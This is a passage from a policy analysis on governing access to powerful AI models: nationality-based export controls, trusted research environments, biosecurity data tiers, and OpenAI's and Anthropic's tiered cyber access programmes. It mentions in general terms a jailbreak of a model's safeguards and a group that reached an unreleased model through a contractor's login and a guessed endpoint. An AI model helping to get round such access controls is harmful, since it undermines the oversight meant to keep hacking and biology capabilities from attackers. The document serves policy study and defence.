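An internet address shows roughly where a connection comes from, but it is a poor guide to citizenship. A French engineer may be working in Ohio, and an American tourist may be in Paris. Users can also disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends their traffic through a computer elsewhere. Even checking passports would not be enough, because a French citizen with permanent US residency does not count as a foreign person. Anthropic would have needed to collect immigration papers from many of its users and protect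 them from theft.

Business accounts cause a further problem because a company such as Legion may connect its own software to the model. The developer then sees requests from one American customer and may know nothing about the employee who typed them. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on the nationality of AI users.

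No login check can stop an American from emailing a model's answer to a friend abroad. A nationality rule might therefore slow down a foreign agency that needs sustained use of a model, but it protects much less against somebody who needs one dangerous answer.

### The case for stopping first

Officials who hear that a widely used model may help people carry out cyberattacks cannot be sure how bad the problem is, and attackers may use the jailbreak before a full investigation is finished. Because Anthropic hosted both models, it could switch them back on if an immediate stop proved mistaken, whereas a release of the weights would have been far harder to reverse. A private letter also gave attackers less warning than a public rule with a comment period would have.

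This argument supports a quick stop even when the danger is fairly unlikely, if the possible harm is great enough. But the stop must also prevent some of that harm. If Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, attackers could have switched models in minutes. Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the stop also weakened the cyber capabilities of allied countries.

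Some critics suspected a motive other than safety. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. His reaction does not show why Lutnick issued it, but the government had published no evidence for the order and so could do little to rebut the suspicion.

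The case for a temporary stop is therefore stronger than the case for this order. A flaw in Fable's safeguards would have justified withdrawing it from everyone until Anthropic had fixed the flaw. Export law gives Commerce no general power over what Americans use at home, so the department restricted foreigners' access. Because foreigners were hard to identify, Fable was shut down for everyone.

### Nationality as a test of trust

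Citizenship is relevant to risk because a government can put pressure on its citizens through the law or their families. Clearance investigators ask about foreign relatives for that reason. An order meant to keep a model from Chinese military intelligence could reasonably require closer scrutiny of people and companies that the Chinese government can pressure.

The June order was much cruder than select agent registration and security clearances, which consider citizenship but also check the individual. It put a Canadian programmer in the same class as a Russian intelligence officer but required no check of Americans, so even one with a conviction for hacking needed no licence. Ivins, Snowden and Teixeira were all Americans, so they would not have needed one either.

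Commerce dropped this approach within two weeks. In a letter of 26 June quoted by Axios, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. A Canadian engineer at an approved company could now use the model, while Americans elsewhere still had to wait because Anthropic was restoring access only for the approved organisations.

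Fable 5 stayed under export controls, although it was the version with safeguards for the public. Restoring access in that order makes sense if the government cared mainly about who the users were. An approved organisation can check its employees and has something to lose if one of them misuses the model, while a member of the public who loses access can open a new account. Approval is still an imperfect guide, since an approved organisation can employ someone who would misuse the model, but it at least reflects a decision about a particular organisation, unlike a rule that covers all foreigners.

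### Orders without published criteria

Nobody outside the government could tell what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. The four House members asked what evidence would end the controls, who would decide and how long it would take. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, but he did not describe them. He kept the right to change the list of organisations at any time. When he withdrew the remaining controls four days later, he referred to BIS's evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

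The secrecy kept other developers from learning which flaws would get their own models withdrawn, and kept hospitals and software companies from judging how far to depend on a new model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that private licensing letters were not new but that one this broad was unprecedented. It argued that Commerce should publish guidance on the threat and on the steps that would remove it. Commerce could have done this without explaining the jailbreak to attackers, for example by stating how serious a bypass has to be and which tests a repaired model must pass.

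Published criteria take time to write. CDC took almost five years to remove *Brucella* from the select agent list through a public procedure, while Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. In an emergency, officials may have to act before they can fully explain why. An emergency order is easier to defend if it expires on a fixed date unless officials publish their reasons. No such limit has been reported in Lutnick's letter.

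Anthropic supported giving officials the power to block unsafe models through a process that Congress had set out in law and that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, along with protection against political favouritism, a few days before the letter arrived.

Congress has since considered giving the government an explicit power of this kind. A House bill unveiled in July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft would let it block unsafe models and would give AI companies a legal duty of care (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both chambers in November, but on 1 December it was still unclear what AI policy Congress would pursue (Lau, Frame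 and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass by early January will lapse.

Unlike the June order, the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips depends on where a customer company or its parent is based, rather than on each user's citizenship. It also concerns a physical product that export law already covers. BIS treats a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer of the chips, which gives the agency a clearer legal basis than it had for Fable, though still an uncertain one.

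The rule can still affect who gets a model. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier also needs a licence when remote customers use the computing power to train or supply models for companies in the restricted group. The rule sets no criteria for withdrawing a model because of a flaw in its safeguards, but it also lets BIS impose licence requirements on individual companies by letter. BIS can keep these letters confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether another AI developer has received one.

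## Are the rules for sensitive data a closer model?

The Commerce Department struggled to apply export law to Fable 5 because people used the model without receiving a copy. Statistical offices have let researchers use data in this way for about twenty years. They hold tax records, census returns and other personal data that researchers need, and these files are as easy to copy as model weights. Some data holders let approved researchers download the records under a contract. Others make them work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing setting where they can analyse the records but not take them away.

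### The Five Safes

Trusted research environments across the UK use a framework called the Five Safes, which came from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), according to the British government's *The Five Safes Framework*. Whoever runs a data service has to answer five questions, which the website *The Five Safes* sets out:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the data?
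- Safe people: will these researchers use it properly?
- Safe data: how much could the records themselves reveal about somebody?
- Safe settings: does the place of work prevent misuse and mistakes?
- Safe outputs: could the results expose anyone?

HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* describes these as adjustable controls, so a data holder can relax one if it tightens another. A statistical office might let anyone download a file with much of its detail obscured, but show nearly complete records only to a few accredited people in a secure setting.

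The rules for pathogens, secrets and exports have rough equivalents for everything except safe outputs. The closest match to safe outputs is probably the certificate that a laboratory must now sign before it ships an inactivated select agent.

### From accreditation to published results

Suppose an economist wants to know whether apprenticeships raise earnings, and needs to link school records to tax records. She begins with Safe Researcher Training from the ONS or the UK Data Service, the most common route to accreditation in the UK according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). The UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework* explains that her project also needs approval, for which the owners of the data must agree that the research serves the public good, and that for government records the Digital Economy Act also requires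 the facility where she will work to be accredited.

She then logs on to a remote computer with no open connection to the internet. Codes have replaced the names in the records. She can run whatever statistics her project allows, but she can't copy a file to her own laptop. OpenSAFELY, a platform for English health records, is stricter. Researchers send their code to the platform, which runs it on the patients' records and keeps a public log of every job.

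When she has her results, she asks to take them out, and a checker looks for anything that could reveal facts about one person. A table row that covers a single apprentice is an obvious case, but others are harder to spot. Suppose one table gives average earnings of £24,000 for the 20 apprentices in a town, and another gives £23,500 for the 19 who are under 30. The 20 earn £480,000 in total and the 19 earn £446,500, so the one older apprentice must earn £33,500. Each table looks safe alone, and a checker who saw them months apart could easily approve both.

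### Downloads under contract

NIH uses contracts to control access to dbGaP, its Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, which holds genetic and health data from thousands of studies. A researcher describes her project, her university co-signs the request, and an NIH committee decides whether to approve it. If the committee approves, she can download the data to her university's computers. NIH then depends largely on her and the university to follow the contract's terms.

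Even summary statistics can identify people. In 2008 geneticists showed that somebody who already had a person's DNA profile could tell from a study's published averages whether that person had taken part. NIH then put many of those averages under the same controls as the individual data.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the committees can take months, and that scientists have complained of decisions that seemed arbitrary or aimed at blocking unpopular lines of study. Appealing is difficult or impossible. A contract therefore doesn't necessarily let researchers start sooner, although once they have the data they can use any software they like.

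### How UK Biobank's data came up for sale

UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic, health and lifestyle data on 500,000 British volunteers, has been moving from contracts towards a trusted research environment. According to its inquiry report (UK Biobank, 2026), from 2012 approved researchers could download de-identified records, without names or addresses, under a contract that required them to delete the files when their project ended. In 2020 UK Biobank opened an online platform for its whole-genome sequences, and in August 2024 it made the platform the only way for nearly everyone to access its data. But researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether a results file also contained participants' records.

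On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was on offer on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings. Most offered help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer participants' records, one of them for all 500,000 people. UK Biobank linked all three to projects it had approved at Chinese hospitals. One hospital said that a postgraduate outside the project had used a registered colleague's login, and another said that a temporary employee had done the same. The inquiry had little chance to verify these explanations. Alibaba removed the listings. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, although a firm working for it obtained what appeared to be one set of participants' records.

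UK Biobank's approval process did not cover the two people who reportedly borrowed logins. A check on outputs could still have stopped them, because a file with a row for each participant is suspicious no matter who is logged in. Such a check would make it much harder to take half a million records. The inquiry concluded that it should make a repeat impossible, but that is probably too strong, since a patient thief could photograph a screen or smuggle out a few records at a time.

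The older downloads may be a bigger problem. Researchers who shared their code online sometimes posted participants' data by mistake, and one file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 people (Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*). In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute says that UK Biobank data leaked publicly hundreds of times in a year, and that about 700 institutions had yet to confirm deleting their copies. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants in March that he had no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly. Rocher replies that two known facts about a person can be enough to find them in the leaked data. Both may be right, because someone who identified a neighbour would have no reason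 to report it.

UK Biobank had described its old system using the Five Safes. medConfidential, which campaigns on medical privacy, points out in *Biobank’s assurances get broken yet again* that UK Biobank counted a contract with security terms as a "safe setting" and a review of researchers' publications as "safe outputs". The usual definitions require a secure environment and approval of results before release. The framework is not binding in itself, so a data holder can claim all five safes while leaving out the most expensive ones.

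### What the shutdown cost researchers

UK Biobank closed its platform to everyone in April (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026), and more than 20,000 researchers lost access (SC Media, *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*). Louise Thomas, who studies medical images at the University of Westminster, told the Science Media Centre that PhD students were stuck and work had "ground to a halt". She also objected to a permanent ban on downloads, saying that models that analyse images can take months to develop and run, and that doing this on the platform was not feasible.

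Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, promised a gradual reopening from September and extended every project by six months. At first, researchers would not be able to download any results. Staff would then check a limited number by hand, and software would take over by early 2027. The reopening was delayed, and although an outside security firm approved the platform in October, UK Biobank was still waiting in mid-November for permission from the government and the bodies that control NHS data (Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026)). The University of Manchester's notice for a December meeting, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), describes the data as reopening in stages. UK Biobank has stopped accepting new projects, and hoped to start again in late 2026.

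These delays show how disruptive it is to add an output check in a crisis to a service that thousands of people already depend on. They are weaker evidence about a trusted research environment that has had one from the start, though the shortage of people to check results by hand would slow down any large service.

### Biosecurity data levels

The same methods could protect data that is dangerous because of what an AI model can learn from it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose five biosecurity data levels (BDLs) for data on pathogens. They say these levels are related to biosafety levels only in name, and data at BDL-3 need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory. But a blog post on the proposal, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), describes it as modelled on the laboratory system, so the name may well cause confusion.

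| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biology | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access | Logs, limits on the amount of data, alerts for unusual behaviour |
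| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users with a verified identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | Trusted research environment, decoy data, checks on typing patterns |
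| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance | Trusted research environment, facial recognition, records of where data came from |

The upper levels consist largely of functional data, which records what a genetic change does. For example, a laboratory might make thousands of variants of one viral protein and measure how well each escapes human antibodies. A model could use these results to predict which new variants would escape.

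Besides technical controls, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as universities with government grants. A scientist would classify her data before collecting it, and a committee would review her decision by a guaranteed deadline. She could appeal to an independent body, which NIH's applicants generally can't do.

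### Would controlling the data work?

There is some evidence that withholding data makes a model less capable. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out many viruses during training. ESM3 did noticeably worse on tests about viruses, and Evo 2 was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors then fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses. It became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen, and at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 escape immunity.

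The fine-tuning experiment supports the idea that the data matters, but it also shows how easily someone can add back what a developer left out. Many virus sequences are already public and, like published weights, cannot be recalled. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this and would control only new data. That makes most sense for functional data, much of which laboratories have yet to produce. It does little at BDL-1, where a modeller can already download a large collection of sequences.

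A more serious difficulty is that functional data may not be necessary. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will thrive. They say the levels would need revision if large models can learn enough that way. They call the present list a set of hypotheses and want experiments that train models with and without particular datasets. Until someone runs those experiments, officials would be restricting some virology based on a plausible guess.

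Virologists' experience with select agents also gives them reason to fear the burden. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that most biological data would stay at BDL-0, that clear definitions would prevent arguments about which rules apply, and that Congress should pay for a shared research environment so that small laboratories could comply. They would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But somebody would have to decide when an outbreak is significant, and a delay of a few weeks could hold up early work on tests and vaccines. Regular reviews of the levels are also hard to carry out, as the slow delisting of *Brucella* shows.

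Some of the proposed controls don't work well yet. At BDL-3 the scheme calls for confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from the people who run the computers. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that keeping data hidden this way throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. The scheme also depends on other countries adopting it, because foreign laboratories could publish similar data.

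### Where a hosted model differs

Hosted access to an AI model is much like access to data through a trusted research environment. In both, the holder keeps the valuable file and can monitor its use. Shevlane described an arrangement in which a researcher sends a developer a program to run on the model's internals. OpenSAFELY handles patients' records in almost exactly the same way. If a researcher trains a model on hazardous data inside a trusted research environment, Bloomfield and colleagues would not let her take the weights out, because someone might be able to extract the data from them.

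But a hosted model has no equivalent of a safe summary that a checker can release while keeping the sensitive material inside. The economist needs only an average, so a checker can withhold individual payslips without spoiling her work. With a hosted model, the answers that have to be checked for danger are also what the user came for. If a vaccine researcher asks how to make a virus grow better in the laboratory, the useful part of the answer may be the dangerous part. A filter that removes it leaves her with nothing useful, and one that lets it through would give the same help to somebody planning an attack.

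Checking outputs is also harder for an AI developer than for a statistical office. The office can take days to decide whether each table identifies someone. A developer's filters have to screen an answer within seconds, and the danger of that answer depends partly on who will read it. Some safety research avoids this problem because the researcher needs only a summary of the results. For example, an evaluator could report that a model answered 62 of 100 virology questions correctly while the answers themselves stayed on the developer's servers.

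## How do AI developers now decide who gets their most capable models?

A filter cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who types the same question, so during 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began checking who some of their users were and relaxing the filters for those who passed. Most of this has happened in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders often need the same help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone who wants to repair the flaws or someone who wants to exploit them.

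### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could prove their identity through an automated check, while organisations that wanted more permissive models needed a partnership with the company. OpenAI expected many models that were good at hacking to become widely available soon, some with open weights, and wanted defenders to have a head start. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

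In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how the company's models respond when different users ask for working attack code for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. For an ordinary user, GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a program that checks whether a site runs an affected version. For a verified defender, it writes the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but refuses to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserved for a smaller group, prepares that attack too and tries it out on a test server.

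A verified defender still used GPT-5.5, with only the safeguards changed. The smaller group got a different model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer security requests but did not intend to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

By late November the programme was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and had two tiers. OpenAI describes Daybreak Blue as suitable for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Adults can apply for it on their own, but they need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is logging in (OpenAI). Daybreak Red is for advanced security tests and research into new flaws, and only organisations can apply for it.

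The access a tier gives also depends on the model's hazard class, much as the precautions in a biology laboratory depend on both the organism and the procedure. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra, it does so only if the user belongs to an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red, so an independent researcher with Blue gets the same safeguards as the public. On GPT-6.2 Astra, Blue has no effect and the user needs Red. Red also gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model. GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval, and requests sent through OpenAI's programming interface must come from an approved internet address.

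Approved users still have to switch Daybreak on, so their ordinary work can stay under the usual filters. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't offer Daybreak to their customers.

OpenAI is warier of customers whose activity it cannot see, such as businesses that arrange for it to keep no record of their requests or that reach its models through another company's platform. When it released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it warned that it might limit these customers' access to permissive models. Daybreak approval does not give a customer the right to have no records kept.

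OpenAI also restricts GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology research, to approved users. Cybersecurity has the more developed rules.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected technology and security companies because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic ruled out a public release until it had adequate safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI*. The companies belonged to Project Glasswing, and only its members could use the model at all.

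Anthropic gradually widened access. In August it extended Mythos 5's security functions to more defenders, partly through other companies' products, and offered $35 million in usage credits to developers of open-source software (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026). On 6 October it reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. The program had previously offered a single level of access to some less restricted models.

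| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum number of users | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Photo ID or business registration, and a description of the work |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Evidence of expertise, and background checks on staff |
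| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | The same security controls and more, plus a review with the US government |

All three tiers cover the same models, including Mythos 5.1, so an independent researcher with Defense Access can use a successor to the model that Anthropic reserved for Glasswing members in April. Higher tiers relax the cybersecurity safeguards further but leave the biology filters in place. A power-grid tester in the highest tier therefore gets no extra help with biological viruses. No tier permits extortion, mass destruction of data or several other activities.

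A small company that tests clients' security by breaking into their networks can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a company without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must provide public information about its services and a recent client reference, contract or test report. It must also declare that it runs background checks on its staff, uses devices it controls and restricts outgoing network traffic. Anthropic accepts the company's word for these controls, whereas inspectors visit select agent laboratories.

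Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, though demand was causing delays in late 2026. Even so, the process is far quicker than getting a first Top Secret clearance. If Anthropic approves the company, an administrator adds members of the team named in the application. If the company has more than 75 users on Anthropic's developer platform, they all lose the extra access there until the company removes somebody.

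The company still can't use the model on a client's network without separate approval. This is normally for a "managed service", in which the company's own staff operate the model, check the results and give the client a finished report. The client never sees the model's raw answers. This is a little like the output check in a trusted research environment, except that the company checks its own work.

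Anthropic normally requires everyone in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Customers who already have an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models can keep that exemption. Access through Amazon's Bedrock platform is more limited because Bedrock does not yet let people review the alerts that Anthropic's automatic monitoring raises. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its rules, it can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion". Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

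Both companies pair looser filters with closer supervision or stricter account security. This is sensible as long as somebody acts on the alerts.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that a small group was using Mythos Preview without authorisation. The group belonged to a private Discord channel that collected information about unreleased AI models, and had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model. According to The Next Web, they showed Bloomberg screenshots and gave a live demonstration, so they are unlikely to have invented the story.

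One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group used this person's access and then guessed the model's online location. It could guess this because hackers had earlier taken information about Anthropic's practices from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models. The group had reportedly not used Mythos for cyberattacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published its report. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

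Glasswing was selective about which companies could join, but an outside group apparently gained access to the model through a supplier. Vetting partners is of limited use if the people who maintain or test the system can access the same model with weaker checks.

The group's members also seem to have been curious rather than malicious. A spy with the same access would have had no reason to contact a journalist, so the case doesn't show whether anyone else got in.

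Approved users can also share their logins, as two people at Chinese hospitals reportedly did with UK Biobank's data. The current rules make this harder. Anyone who obtains an API key, a kind of password that lets a program send requests to a model, can use it until it expires. Anthropic therefore made customers with Defense Access replace their API keys at least every seven days, and announced that it would stop accepting these keys on 15 December. A hardware key is harder to share with someone in another city, though an approved user can still pass on the model's answers.

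### The government's part

The executive order of June 2026 told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop secret tests of how well AI models can hack. The agencies had 60 days to develop the tests and set a threshold, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). They also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of early access to any model that crossed the threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross it.

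The order also gives the government a role in choosing the "trusted partners" who get such a model early, but A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes that it sets no criteria for selecting them. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or releasing models (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*).

Officials were influencing who got new models before the arrangement was complete. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 unnamed customers approved by the administration. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release at the administration's request, although OpenAI said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI objected to this kind of government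 process becoming "the long-term default" and hoped to release the model more widely within weeks.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department's export order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had good reason to think refusing might hurt the company.

In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding which organisations got new models from both companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, repeats the report and says that government approval of the Glasswing and Daybreak partner lists is already compulsory. The Greek news outlet Reporter says that such a requirement might follow. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases, and said the companies still decided when and how widely to release their models.

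The published rules from late 2026 suggest a narrower role for government, though they would not reveal a private arrangement. Anthropic mentions government review only for Specialized Access, and OpenAI describes only its own review of Daybreak applications. Anthropic does not explain what officials look for, so a company that wants to test a power grid cannot easily tell how to satisfy them.

### Who should choose the users?

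A bank that gets a powerful model early can find and fix flaws in its own systems before attackers find them, while a rival without access stays exposed. A security firm with access can offer its clients a better service than competitors without it. Whoever approves the users therefore affects which companies do well, and a developer may be tempted to favour its largest customers.

OpenAI has accepted part of this objection. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, told CNN that the company should not decide alone who gets its tools. She wanted defences to reach beyond "the Fortune 50 or the biggest fanciest companies that can afford to pay" (Gold (2026), in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). That month OpenAI opened its programme to vetted federal, state and local agencies. The company also says that buying its products does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

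At the time, Anthropic defended tighter control, arguing that releasing models more gradually was necessary to slow the arms race that AI had started among hackers. With its October tiers, it moved some way towards OpenAI's position by admitting individuals and small firms. But a new firm with excellent testers would still have to wait until it had been registered for a year, unless it had a recognised credential.

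The companies have also answered some of the complaints about secret criteria. Anthropic now states publicly what evidence applicants for Red Team Access need. OpenAI promised "objective criteria" for its programme, but one factor it considers for Daybreak is how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general, which is a matter of judgement.

Anthropic's grounds for refusal leave room for judgement too. The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company considers whether somebody might divert the model's abilities, and whether the laws that apply to an organisation could force it to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the armed forces, intelligence agencies or police. These concerns are reasonable and resemble the questions export officials ask about a foreign buyer, but an applicant can't tell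 how much weight each one carries.

Neither company's published rules mention an appeal to anyone outside the company, which select agent approvals and security clearances both normally allow. Being allowed to reapply in seven days helps an applicant who forgot a document, but does little for one who thinks the developer was unfair.

### Grading biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes more explicit rules for AI tools that biologists use to predict or design proteins, viruses and other biological systems. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biosecurity. The framework has four risk levels and treats downloading a tool differently from using it on somebody else's servers.

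| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from a wide range of genetic sequences, without laboratory tests of its results | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
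| 4, high | Learns from dangerous pathogens' genomes, with new laboratory data on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

A developer that hosts a tool above the lowest danger level can apply the checks for the level below, because it keeps control of the tool and so needs to know less about each user. Hosting can also make a tool easier to use for scientists who lack powerful computers or programming skills.

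A scientist who wants to use a hosted level 3 tool would need a working email address or phone number and a connection to a suitable institution. To download it, she would also have to show identification or speak to the provider, and prove that she belongs to the scientific community, for example through her publications. For a level 4 download, the provider would check her project plans and perhaps contact a colleague who knows about the work.

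Carter and Butchello adapted these checks from companies that make DNA to order. When somebody orders a dangerous sequence, those companies often also ask for approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The framework draws on interviews and a workshop with specialists, and nobody has yet measured how many malicious users its checks would stop. Several of the specialists worried that the usual signs of legitimacy favour rich, established universities, especially over those in poorer countries. Carter and Butchello recommend flexible criteria, and one of their interviewees wanted a person to make the decisions, which would be fairer to unusual applicants but slower and more expensive.

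### Matching credentials to answers

A general chatbot can't have a single risk level, because it may answer both school biology questions and dangerous ones. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes grading the answers instead. Suppose a user asks which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, but an attacker could use it as one of several innocent-looking steps towards a virus that escapes immunity. In Wybitul's example, the developer would give this answer only to people with a biosafety certificate. Anyone with verified identification could get gene-editing instructions, and everybody could get basic biology.

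Requiring credentials for requests that a developer already refuses would help honest users, who could get an answer by proving who they are. It is harder to decide whether to require them for questions that a model now answers for anyone. Wybitul estimates that even a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. That average is a little misleading, because virologists would bear most of the burden.

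A biosafety certificate also shows only that someone has been trained, not that they have good intentions. Bruce Ivins could easily have got one. Wybitul's stronger claim is that credentials would make attackers easier to trace and deter many of them, which seems plausible for amateurs. A developer could also use the records to see which scientist asked each sensitive question, so he calls for strong privacy rules.

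The scheme also needs a reliable way to sort answers into categories, and nobody had tested one for this purpose when Wybitul wrote. He suggests that when a classifier's result is uncertain, the developer could allow the answer but log it for review. Neither Daybreak nor Anthropic's tiers have a separate grade like this, in which only the monitoring changes.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) makes part of the sorting easier to test. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions in three groups. A model should refuse to answer 249 of them for nearly everyone, because they concern matters such as obtaining a dangerous pathogen. It could answer another 149 for verified researchers, on subjects such as general methods for engineering viruses. It should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless. Questions about select agents are labelled, so a developer could apply a stricter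 rule to them. Developers can use the questions to check whether a filter treats each group as the specialists intended, but not whether verified users are honest.

### Public bodies as gatekeepers

Toh and Jain propose a three-tier model in which an independent public body, such as a national AI safety institute, would certify each system's tier instead of the developer. That body would assess how capable the system is, how independently it acts, how much harm it could do in its field, and what uses the developer offers it for. The strictest result would decide the tier, so a model of middling ability could be placed in the top tier because it can obtain resources or start other AI agents without anyone's approval. Only vetted organisations could use top-tier systems, and nobody could download them.

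This would deal with the complaint that private companies choose the winners, provided the public body published its criteria. The choice of Sol's first customers shows that government involvement alone does not guarantee published criteria. Toh and Jain want a standards organisation to publish the criteria and the evidence required for each tier. They acknowledge that thresholds set by law are slow and coarse. OpenAI went from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 in about seven months, with several versions in between, and the public body would have had to grade each one.

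## Where does the comparison with physical hazards fail?

A public body that graded OpenAI's models would face a new version every few weeks, while most entries on the select agent list stay the same for years. Models also differ in other ways from the hazards that the older regimes control. Those regimes assume that nobody can copy the hazard unnoticed, that its owner can count it, and that its danger is known before work starts. They also assume that few people have a legitimate use for it, that dangerous uses look different from harmless ones, that substitutes are scarce, and that it does not act on its own. Even pathogens and secrets do not fully meet these assumptions, but a model breaks most of them once its weights are public. More of them hold when users can reach the model only through a hosted service.

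### Copying and counting

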